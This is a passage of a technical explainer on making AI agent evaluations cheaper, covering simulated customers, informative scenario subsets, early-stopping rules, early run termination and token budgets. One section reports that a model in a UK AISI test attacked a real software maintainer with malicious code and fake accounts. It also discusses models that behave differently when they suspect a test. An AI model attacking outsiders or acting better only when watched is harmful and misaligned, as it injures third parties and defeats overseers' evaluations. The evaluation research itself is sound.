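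The same thing can happen in tests of self-driving cars. If the simulator supplies the true positions of surrounding objects, a car with good driving decisions and poor cameras will score higher than one with slightly worse decisions and much better cameras.

Even when a lenient simulator ranks agents correctly, it can make the difference between them harder to see. Suppose easy customers eliminate half of every agent's failures. Two agents with true success rates of 60% and 70% will then score 80% and 85%, so a 10-point lead shrinks to 5. If each agent gets separate scenarios, the tester needs about two and a half times as many runs to detect the lead. The extra runs use up part of the saving from the cheaper simulator.

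*USERARENA* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a real experiment with eight simulators and 10,000 simulated shoppers. In the real experiment, a large Asian shopping platform showed two groups of shoppers product recommendations ranked in different ways and recorded how much more often one group clicked. The ranking that drew more clicks from real shoppers also did so in all eight simulators, but the size of the effect ranged from 0.004 to 2.15 times the real one.

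The best simulator, a small model called Qwen3.5-2B trained on records of real shopping sessions, gave 0.71 times the real effect. Without that training, the same model gave 0.004. Two much larger general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, overstated the effect by factors of 1.6 and 2.2. In this case, realistic training data helped more than a bigger model.

The simulators' agreement on the direction of the effect is weaker evidence than it looks. All eight compared the same pair of rankings, the paper gives no margins of error for the ratios, and a simulated effect 0.004 times the size of the real one is hard to distinguish from zero. Their disagreement on the size of the effect is more convincing, and it matters to a business deciding whether an improvement is worth its cost.

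There is even less evidence for customer service agents. Zhou and colleagues and *Lost in Simulation* each had people talk to only one agent, so neither study can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes how to test this by ranking several agents by simulated users' reactions and comparing the result with a reference ranking. The comparison uses Kendall's tau, which is the share of agent pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Five agents form ten pairs, so if eight pairs agree and two disagree, tau is 0.6. In the paper's own application, however, the same language model labelled the reactions of both simulated and real users. If it misreads both in the same way, the rankings could agree because of that shared error.

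Until better evidence exists, the shop should identify what the two versions do differently and check whether its simulator is realistic in that respect. The simulator passes this check for a change to the refund calculation, but not for a change that adds six questions.

### Models that recognise the test

A language model may recognise that it is in a simulation and behave differently as a result. If this shifts the success or failure rate by *d* points in a share *a* of runs, the bias in the overall rate is *a* × *d* points. Unlike the bias from a simulated customer's patience, this bias depends on whether the model under test recognises the simulation.

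UK AISI ran into this problem while investigating one of its own tests. In July 2026 it gave several models a practice network to attack, under conditions that its *Incident Report* describes as deliberately permissive, including access to the open internet. These conditions made the test realistic but also dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attack did no harm. During the run, the model referred to the real people it was targeting as "personas".

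Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the episode to see whether this mistaken belief explained the attack. They cut off the record just before the malicious submission, replaced what remained with a summary, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the test. Another language model wrote the tools' responses, so nothing reached the internet.

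The extra information did not change the attack rate, and Mythos 5 attacked in every run even with all 16 additions. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, with about four additions it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person. An explicit section telling it not to attack reduced the rate to 3 runs out of 25. In a separate replay by Anthropic, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

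AISI's replay had lower fidelity than the original test, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognized it as a simulation so often that the researchers left its results out. They did include Astra in a broader test, which used 100 simulated security challenges to check whether eight models would attack outsiders to complete a task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
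|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The bias could go in either direction. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack because it expects nobody to get hurt, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% may overestimate how often it would attack on the real internet. A model that suspects it is being tested for good behaviour may hold back, which would make its rate too low.

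This second kind of suspicion makes the comparison between old and new Claude models hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of its runs. The newer Claude models did so much more often and attacked much less, so they may be safer or better at recognising a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to safer models. The argument that bias cancels out when models are compared fails here, because the bias probably changed between generations.

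Robot tests show a similar pattern with smaller numbers. In *SayDo* (2026), language models handled hazardous tasks either in a single reply or by controlling a simulated robot step by step. Among the runs with readable reasoning, the models suspected a test in 19% of the single replies and 6% of the step-by-step runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. If that 15-point gap applied to 6% of runs, simulation would understate the rate of unsafe actions by only 0.9 points. The true effect could be larger, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It could also be smaller, because suspicion may be more common on tasks where models are careful anyway.

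Experiments that change the model's suspicion directly are better evidence, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which adding or removing such thoughts changed how often models took covert actions. A 2026 study of open models found small effects at most. The size of the problem probably depends on the model and on what the test measures. Suspicion should matter less in a test of whether a refund agent can find an order than in a test of whether a model will misbehave.

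More realistic simulators may help, and AISI is working on them. But suspicion of fabricated results rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra, so a simulator that is realistic enough for this year's models may not be for next year's.

Models also mistake real environments for simulations. In four other incidents, Anthropic says, evaluators told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take misbehaviour in a simulation seriously even if the model has said that nothing around it is real.

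## Running fewer or shorter tests

The shop can also save money while keeping the same simulated customers. It can drop scenarios that provide little information, stop the test once the answer is precise enough, or end a conversation as soon as its outcome is clear.

### Keeping only the informative scenarios

A scenario that every agent passes, or every agent fails, doesn't help distinguish good agents from bad ones. Researchers first used this fact to shorten question-and-answer benchmarks. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computing needed for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Their method, Flash-HELM, tests every model with little computing, then uses much more on only the leaders. tinyBenchmarks used 100 questions to estimate scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,000 questions, with an error of about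 2%.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, tried a simple version of this on agents, keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks across seven benchmarks. Hugging Face puts the saving at 2- to 3.5-fold, while the paper's task counts imply 1.8- to 3.3-fold.

The reason for choosing middling tasks comes from a standard model in educational testing. Let p be an agent's chance of solving a task, and suppose p rises with the agent's ability along an S-shaped (logistic) curve. A small gain in ability then raises p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single outcome. The information in one run is the squared change divided by the variance:

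information = (p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p)

The agent's pass rate multiplied by its failure rate is 0.25 for a task it solves half the time and 0.038 for one it solves 96% of the time. By this measure, one run of the first task provides more signal than six runs of the second.

### Why agents allow smaller savings

Part of the difference comes from the benchmarks' sizes. Cutting MMLU a hundredfold leaves 140 questions, but the same cut would leave less than one of CORE-Bench Hard's 45 tasks.

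Past results for agents are also scarce. Most of the benchmarks in Ndzomga's study had results from 13 to 38 agents, each run once per task. The measured difficulty of a middling task therefore has a standard error of 8 to 14 percentage points, and some tasks will fall in the 30–70% band by chance. Changing the software around the model may also turn a hard task into an easy one.

Some benchmarks have very few tasks of middling difficulty. SciCode had four out of 65, and Ndzomga advises against using the method there. Picking tasks at random is a poor substitute, because an unlucky selection can change the ranking considerably. On Online Mind2Web, the rank correlation between random subsets and the full benchmark ranged from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation for the middling tasks was 0.92.

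These correlations probably make every method look better than it is. The full score includes the same runs as the subset, so a lucky run raises both. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the subset kept 28 of the 50 tasks, so those tasks made up more than half of the full score. Subset scores would correlate less strongly with scores from a fresh run of the whole benchmark.

### A correct ranking can hide a wrong score

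Suppose that of the shop's 100 scenarios, 60 are easy, 20 are medium and 20 are hard. The table shows success rates for the current agent and two possible replacements.

| Version | Easy (60) | Middling (20) | Hard (20) | All 100 | Middling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 96% | 50% | 12% | 70% | 50% |
| A | 96% | 60% | 12% | 72% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 12% | 62% | 60% |

The middling scenarios cost a fifth as much to run, and they correctly rank version A above the current agent. But they put the current agent's success rate at 50%, when it is 70%. They also miss a new fault that makes version B fail one easy request in five, so B looks 10 points better than the current agent when it is 8 points worse on the full set.

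A tester can estimate the full score with a formula fitted to earlier agents. In Ndzomga's tests, such formulas explained 90% of the variation in scores in the easiest case. That fell to 65% for agents built on unfamiliar software and to 54% when the formula predicted scores for a random fifth of the agents. Rankings were more reliable, and the best selection methods still put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order when the software was unfamiliar.

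In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) found more accurate formulas for predicting scores on question-and-answer and coding benchmarks from a subset of the questions. The predicted scores are still too low for the best models and too high for the worst. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao advise against using their subsets on models much stronger or weaker than those used to choose the questions, because a much stronger model may answer every question in the subset correctly.

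New models are usually stronger, so this warning applies to many of the tests that matter most. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested a related shortcut on 27 models, using only results from before each model's release to predict its scores on benchmarks that had not yet been run on it. A few real results from the new model improved the predictions more than adding old models to the data did.

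Ndzomga recommends reporting only rankings from a reduced set, and running the full benchmark occasionally as a check and after any large jump in capability. The shop could similarly run the 20 middling scenarios after each small change and all 100 before a release.

### Stopping once the answer is precise enough

Many testers decide the number of runs in advance and finish them all, even if the answer was clear halfway through. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents a free program from the UK AI Security Institute, called optstop, that stops a test early. It works as follows:

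1. The tester divides the test into groups, usually one model on one task, and chooses how precise each answer must be.
2. After every few runs, optstop estimates the group's success rate and a 97% credible interval. This is the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, and it has a 97% chance of containing the true rate if the program's assumptions are correct.
3. If the interval is narrower than the chosen width, 5 points in the main experiments, the group stops. A similar rule can end the repeats of a single question sooner.
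4. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it. The real interval must then be narrower than 1 point.
5. If the interval has almost stopped shrinking, the group stops anyway.

The extra caution in step 4 is there because a string of failures can look like a precise answer. By the 3/n rule, 120 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 2.5%. Pilditch tested the step on artificial data with a true success rate of 0.65%. Without the caution, optstop stopped after 120 runs and estimated 2.7%, while with it, optstop continued to 910 runs and estimated 0.8%. In that test, the caution applied below a threshold of 10%. The default threshold is 1%, so an early estimate of 2.7% might not trigger the caution. A tester looking for rare successes should consider raising the threshold.

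### What optstop saved

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings. Each had about 200 questions or writing tasks, repeated ten times, for a total of about 2,000 runs. Pilditch completed all the runs in order to compare the full result with the result at the point where optstop would have stopped.

| Kind of score | Tasks | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Maths, science and general-knowledge questions | 59–84% |
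| Whole marks from 0 to 10 | Writing | 57–92% |
| Continuous marks | Writing | 93–97% |

Stopping early changed the score by an average of 0.6 points out of 100, and by 2.2 at most. It saves more when results are graded on a finer scale than pass or fail, because each result gives more information.

None of these settings involved long agent runs, so the savings may not carry over to them. Pilditch measured the savings against a plan with ten repeats per question, far more than most agent tests use. The three right-or-wrong tests needed between 318 and 815 runs to reach the target precision, so optstop would not have shortened a plan to run 200 tasks once each.

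The interval also covers only the questions in the test, not the wider population they came from. On the shop's 100 scenarios, the interval would account only for the variance of 0.09 between repeats, and optstop's rule would stop the test after about 680 of 1,000 runs. The interval would be 5 points wide, but it would contain the agent's success rate on refund requests in general only about half the time.

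Pilditch's own simulation shows the same gap. Intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to small samples, but the missing variance between questions is enough to explain it. That variance was as large as the variance left after ten repeats of each question. An interval that includes only the variance left after repeats is too narrow by a factor of √2 and should contain the true rate 82% of the time.

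Testers also need to shuffle the questions, because a test that starts with the easy ones and stops early will give too high a score. The institute's Inspect software can do this, but the option is off by default.

### Why repeated peeking misleads

Suppose someone flips a fair coin 1,000 times and then checks whether the share of heads differs significantly from half. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, the chance of a false alarm is 5%. Now suppose they check after every 100 flips and stop at the first significant result. The chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%, because any of the ten checks can produce one. If they keep flipping and checking forever, a false alarm is certain.

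The same thing happens if the shop compares two equally good versions of its agent, checks the result every 100 runs, and declares a winner at the first significant difference. Stopping because an interval is narrow does less harm, since the width depends mostly on the number of runs. The exception is a score near 0% or 100%, because the usual formula gives a misleading zero-width interval after a short streak of identical results.

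Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades by planning a fixed number of looks at the data and using a stricter significance threshold at each one. For ten looks, Stuart Pocock's 1977 rule raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.56 standard errors, which brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. The confidence interval becomes 30% wider, so reaching the original width takes 1.7 times as many runs.

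*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to the results of 206 models that interpret images and text, checking after every batch of 100 questions. Stopping when the interval reached ±2.5 points saved 80% of the cost of the full benchmark.

They also describe rules that stop for other reasons, such as when a score is clearly above or below a required level. These can save far more runs than a rule that stops at a set precision. Suppose the shop needs to know only whether its agent succeeds at least 60% of the time, and the true rate is 70%. With a new scenario for each run and Pocock's threshold for ten looks, the whole interval will typically be above 60% after about 140 runs. Narrowing a 97% interval to a total width of 5 points would take almost 1,600 runs.

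Bayesian statisticians don't consider peeking a problem. Pilditch cites their argument that a credible interval depends only on the data and the assumptions made beforehand, so the reason for stopping is irrelevant. This is true for how someone who accepts those assumptions interprets the interval. But an outside reader of many test reports would want to know whether 97% of such intervals contain the truth, and the argument doesn't guarantee that they will.

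### Tests that allow any number of looks

Pocock's method requires the tester to decide in advance how many times to check the results. Anytime-valid methods remove that restriction, and a bet on a coin illustrates how.

A gambler starts with $1 and bets a fifth of their money on heads before each flip of a coin, at even odds. Heads multiplies the money by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. If the coin is fair, the average of the two is 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance that their money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches $20, they can conclude that the coin isn't fair, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, even though they looked after every flip.

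If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the gambler reaches $20 after about 150 flips on average. An ordinary one-sided test that checks the results only once needs about the same number of flips for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. The gambler can stop earlier after a lucky run and keep going after an unlucky one. The average depends on the size of the bet, though, and betting a fifth of the money on each flip is the best choice for a 60% coin.

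To get an interval, a tester places a separate set of bets against every possible success rate and keeps the rates that no bet has rejected. Statisticians call the gambler's running total an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to test language models and adds two ways to reach an answer sooner. A cheaper model first guesses the score of every item, and the method then tends to check the items where the guess is most likely to be wrong. After each check, it updates its estimate:

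estimate = (known scores + guesses for the rest) / N + (true score − guess) / (N × q)

N is the number of items, and q is the probability the method had of picking the item it just checked. Dividing by q prevents the uneven choice of items from biasing the result. The last term, averaged over all the items the method might have picked, equals the total error in the remaining guesses divided by N.

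In the experiments, CELEUS reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer checked items than other methods. This reduces only the scoring, because CELEUS collects the tested model's answers to every item before it starts. The shop's judge accounts for only $0.06 of each $0.60 run, so scoring 60% fewer conversations would cut the bill for 1,000 runs by $36. If people did the scoring, at five minutes per conversation, the same reduction would save 50 hours.

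A small set of scenarios also limits how much CELEUS can guarantee about new ones. CELEUS widens its interval to account for the difference between the scenarios in the test and the population they came from, and this extra width shrinks only as N grows. With the shop's 100 scenarios, a 95% guarantee about refund requests in general would add more than 13 points to each side of the interval.

Guarantees for separate categories require even more runs. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) works out a simple case in which a tester combines separate anytime-valid intervals for J equally common categories into one overall anytime-valid interval. The overall interval is at least √J times as wide as one from pooled data. If the shop did this for four kinds of refund request, it would need at least four times as many runs for the same overall precision.

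### Ending a run early

An agent's result is often predictable before the run ends. Shi and colleagues describe a coding run in which the agent made its only change to the source code, a correct one, at step 23 and then spent 22 more steps checking. A run can also look hopeless that early, for example when an agent keeps trying the same edit and getting the same error.

Their program, EarlyEval, ends a run when the outcome seems clear. It uses two classifiers, one to detect signs of success and one to detect signs of failure, both trained on other agents' finished runs on the same benchmark. After each step, the classifiers take as input what the agent has done, the text of its actions and the replies, and the reference solution if the benchmark has one. If either classifier's confidence is high enough, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted outcome. The classifiers are small sets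 of decision trees that take less than a millisecond per step, so they add almost nothing to the cost.

Shi and colleagues tested EarlyEval on more than 21,000 past runs, each time leaving the tested agent's runs out of the training data. The success classifier was reliable only on SWE-bench Verified, so the figures for the other benchmarks come from the failure classifier alone.

| Benchmark | New to the classifiers | Steps saved | Correct predictions | Average change in score |
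|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Model | 26% | 95% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench | Model | 25% | 89% | 2.0 points |
| TerminalBench | Surrounding software | 13% | 92% | 0.9 points |
| Toolathlon | Model | 23% | 97% | 0.9 points |

Ending runs early cuts a larger share of the tokens than of the steps, because the model rereads the most text in the last steps. On Toolathlon, cutting 23% of the steps removed 44% of the input tokens.

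A tester can save more steps by accepting less confident predictions. On SWE-bench Verified, lowering the required confidence from 95% to 75% raised the share of steps saved from 26% to 63%, but it also raised the average change in score from 1.1 points to 4.1.

The two classifiers' mistakes partly cancel out. On SWE-bench Verified, the success classifier ended 20.4% of runs and was wrong in 6.1% of those, which added 1.2 points to the average score. The failure classifier ended 14.4% of runs and was wrong in 3.3% of those, which subtracted 0.5 points. The net increase was 0.8 points. With only the failure classifier, every mistake lowers the score.

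### When old agents are a poor guide to new ones

EarlyEval works less well with new surrounding software than with a new model. At the same confidence threshold on TerminalBench, 82% of the predicted successes were correct when only the model was new, and 69% when the software was new. The share of steps saved by the two classifiers together fell from 35% to 18%. The classifiers rely heavily on patterns in a run, such as how often the agent tests its work, and the software determines those patterns.

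A less obvious problem is that a stronger agent may recover from a situation that defeated every earlier agent, especially if a larger token budget allows it to succeed late. Shi and colleagues' results provide slight evidence of this. In all four tests, the top three agents' scores fell by more than average. On TerminalBench with new models, for example, they lost 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.0 for all 37 agents. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because a wrong prediction of failure can only take away a success, and strong agents have more successes to lose. But the method still underrates the agents that testers are usually most interested in.

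The tests also don't show how well EarlyEval would work on the next generation of models. Shi and colleagues left out one agent at a time and trained on all the others, including newer and stronger ones. But a team testing a new leading model can train only on older agents. To guard against wrong predictions, the team can let a random tenth of the runs that EarlyEval would stop early continue to the end, and count how many it predicted wrongly.

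EarlyEval needs a stock of past runs, so it doesn't work on a new benchmark. Shi and colleagues recommend it for repeated tests during development, but advise running agents to completion for any score a team plans to publish.

EarlyEval may shorten runs by less when it is combined with scenario selection, because agents differ most on middling tasks, so the outcomes of those tasks are probably the hardest to predict. The two methods together would save more than 60% if selecting middling tasks halved the number of runs and EarlyEval still cut each remaining run by a quarter.

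### Small batches save runs, large batches save hours

Testers can apply a stopping rule only to results that have arrived, but testing is fastest when every run starts at once. Suppose the refund test could stop after 680 of its 1,000 planned runs, as in the optstop example. The table shows what the shop would pay, assuming it has a slot for each run in a batch and waits up to 40 minutes for the slowest conversation.

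| Way of running the test | Runs | Cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 680 | $408 | 3.8 days |
| Batches of 50 | 700 | $420 | up to 9.3 hours |
| Batches of 200 | 800 | $480 | up to 2.7 hours |
| All 1,000 at once | 1,000 | $600 | 40 minutes |
| 50 slots kept full | up to 730 | up to $438 | up to 2.5 hours |

Going from single runs to batches of 50 costs $12 more and saves more than three days. Starting a new run whenever one finishes, so that 50 are always in progress, is better still, because no slot waits for the slowest conversation in a batch. When the stopping rule is met, only the runs still in progress are wasted. One of Pilditch's live tests stopped at run 259 for this reason, when the rule alone would have stopped it at run 247.

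Keeping the slots full can make the score too high, though, because the first results to arrive leave out the slow conversations. The shop can avoid this by feeding results to the stopping rule in the order the conversations *started*, even if it has to wait for a slow one.

EarlyEval evaluates each run separately, so it can end runs early without this kind of waiting, even with 1,000 conversations running at once. But the whole test gets shorter only if EarlyEval ends the slowest conversations early.

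If the shop can wait until the next day, it may not need a stopping rule. The half-price batch service would cost about $310 for all 1,000 runs, ignoring any loss of caching. That is about $100 less than the cheapest adaptive test in the table, and the shop would get the full set of results.

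## Letting tests run longer

Ending a run early saves money, but it can miss a success that would have come later, so a run that reaches its limit doesn't show that the system can't do the task. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed "The Last Ones", the 32-step practice attack, until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Models solved about 8% of the institute's shorter security tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

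Longer runs also give an agent time to recover from mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of 1,634 runs on three benchmarks. Agents that fixed an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Some of them may have had easier tasks, so this doesn't prove that the recovery caused the success. But on two of the benchmarks almost every run, including the successful ones, contained at least one tool error, so a tester who stopped each run at its first error would have missed many successes.

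Other failures become more likely as a run gets longer. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step, it will finish 82% of 20-step runs but only 13% of 200-step runs. A tester could calculate the second figure from short runs if mistakes were equally likely at every step, but they may not be. For example, the software around an agent may replace the start of a long conversation with a summary that leaves out the order number, and short runs would end before that happened.

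### Success by budget

Suppose the shop also wants an agent to investigate suspected fraud, which can mean reading months of orders and messages. It tests two models, Sprint and Marathon, and records how many runs have succeeded at each point. (The models and figures are invented.)

| Tokens used | 250,000 | 1 million | 3 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 40% | 50% | 54% | 55% |
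| Marathon | 15% | 35% | 56% | 70% |

Sprint is 15 points better than Marathon with a limit of 1 million tokens, but 15 points worse with a limit of 10 million. If the shop plans to stop its real agent at 1 million tokens to control costs, it should test at that limit and choose Sprint.

The shop can fill in every column from one test by running both models with a limit of 10 million tokens, recording how many tokens each run has used when it succeeds, and calculating the scores for the smaller budgets. METR (2026) notes that this works only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. An agent that knows its limit may plan differently, as a person would with a week rather than a day to finish a job. METR considers the size of this effect unclear. If the real agent will know its limit, separate runs at each limit are safer.

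### Which benchmarks reward longer runs

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured curves like these for 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment covered six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. The rest of the data came from earlier AISI security tests, which covered ten models on a set of 71 short tasks and five models on The Last Ones. Token limits ranged from 5 million to 100 million per run.

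In the main experiment, each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions. In one condition, the model learned after every answer whether the answer was correct, while in the other it learned only that the software had saved its answer. The model could answer up to 999 times per run, but a judge ended the run if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, a summary replaced the older part.

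The next table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that testers usually allow and the one in the study.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
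| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because their usual budgets are already large. According to AISI, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench is a clearer exception, since a budget 600 times larger barely improved performance. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model giving medical advice has no such check.

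McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as level if it rose by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, a rate they calculated from the last doubling. A rise from 60.0% to 60.5% over that doubling, for example, is 0.5 / log₁₀ 2 = 1.7 points per tenfold increase, so that curve would not count as level.

By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the short security tasks at 50 million. Three of the five were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other three benchmarks varied by model.

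The 1-point threshold is easy to cross, though. Each TerminalBench curve is based on 430 runs, so two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to count as continued improvement. The continued rise in the curves therefore doesn't show that a much larger budget would bring large gains.

A higher token limit also can't help a run that ended for some reason other than running out of tokens. When models were told whether their answers were right, 39% of the failed runs on TerminalBench had used up their tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the other failed runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer. Testers should record why each run stopped before they pay for a higher limit.

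### What the curves leave out

These curves cannot fall, because a run counts as a success from its first correct answer onwards, even if the model later replaces that answer with a wrong one. In the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or the last answer. This lowered success rates on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

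Some of the gains also come from being told which answers are wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Such feedback is realistic for a programmer whose code has automatic tests, but not for a fraud investigator, who can't test guesses by accusing one customer after another.

### Newer models gain more

On the six benchmarks with more than one task, newer models solved a larger share of tasks in at least two runs. They were also more consistent on the tasks they could solve, except on HealthBench. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six benchmarks. Most of the improvement therefore came from solving harder tasks more often, rather than from using fewer tokens on the same tasks.

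A low limit hides much of this progress, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI found that an agent typically uses millions of tokens on a job that would take a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. The institute also estimates each model's time horizon, defined here as the length of security task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

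Newer models aren't better at everything, however. On 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, they did worse than their predecessors.

### One long run or ten short ones

A tester can use a token budget for one long run or divide it among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that each used a tenth of it. They counted the ten runs as a success if at least one succeeded, a measure called pass@10.

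| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Fresh attempts help most on questions that a model can answer without tools. On the other three benchmarks, the agent has to do a lot of work before it can succeed, and ten short runs spend tokens on the early steps ten times. Separate runs become the better choice only when each has enough tokens to get through that work.

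Newer models gained less from starting again. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long run than with repeated attempts, although 12 tasks are weak evidence. Repeated attempts also don't help a shop that gets ten fraud reports and can't tell which one is right.

### When more thinking or more time doesn't help

Extra reasoning did not raise the score in 21 of the 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues. They write in their abstract that it reduced accuracy, but the 21 include ties. If extra reasoning made no difference, about 18 of the 36 scores would be lower by chance, or slightly fewer if some were tied. The result is therefore good evidence that spending more on reasoning often did not improve accuracy, but poor evidence that it made accuracy worse.

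The reasoning-effort results also don't contradict the gains from larger token budgets, because reasoning effort affects how much a model thinks at each step, while a token budget limits how long it can keep working. These comparisons used 2025 models, and the "high" setting for Anthropic's models allowed only 4,096 reasoning tokens. McFadyen and colleagues fixed the limit at 16,000 per step and varied the total token budget.

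Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* that extra time can be useless. They gave agents four scientific tasks, each with a specialist model the agent could find and operate. They varied the time limit, the language model, the information in the instructions and two other settings, and ran each of the 432 combinations five times per task.

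In one task, the agent had to estimate galaxies' redshifts from images. A galaxy's redshift indicates how far away it is. The score is R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Information given to the agent | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | −0.44 | −0.71 |
| Name of the right specialist model | −0.51 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| Also how to load and use it | −0.61 | −0.56 | −0.38 |
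| Also a full recipe for the task | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Extra time improved scores only for agents that knew how to use the specialist model but had no recipe. Even with 20 minutes, 66% of their submitted answers were not clearly better than guessing the average. Agents with the recipe matched the specialist's own score within five minutes, so they did not need a longer test.

The averages include only runs in which the agent submitted an answer. A longer limit lets more weak runs finish, which can lower the average without making any run worse. Wiedmann and colleagues found the same pattern among combinations that had finished runs under all three limits, so the additional weak runs probably aren't the whole explanation. They suggest that agents without enough information spend the extra time continuing with a bad approach.

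The effect also depends on the language model. Across three of the tasks, extra time raised the average score of the largest Qwen model but lowered the average scores of the two smaller ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than any other setting, including information. The longest limit was 20 minutes, so the study provides little evidence about agents that work for hours.

Testers need to repeat runs to find out whether extra time helps. Among runs that did clearly better than a trivial answer, about 54% of the variation in scores came from repeating the same combination, so one 5-minute run and one 20-minute run could easily differ by luck alone.

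### The price of a long, realistic test

In AISI's December 2026 test on Zero Energy, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra, a leading model, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. The older GPT-6 Astra took longer and cost more, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs and the older one in 11 of 11, not counting one run that an infrastructure fault cut short.

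At the median prices, those 23 runs cost about $6,700. Building the network took five months, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, so it probably cost far more. Running the models for longer added little expense by comparison, and with a 24-hour limit, at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes would have been failures.

A misconfigured router gave the models a foothold in the network from the start, though no login details, so even long runs couldn't show whether they could have gained that foothold themselves. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

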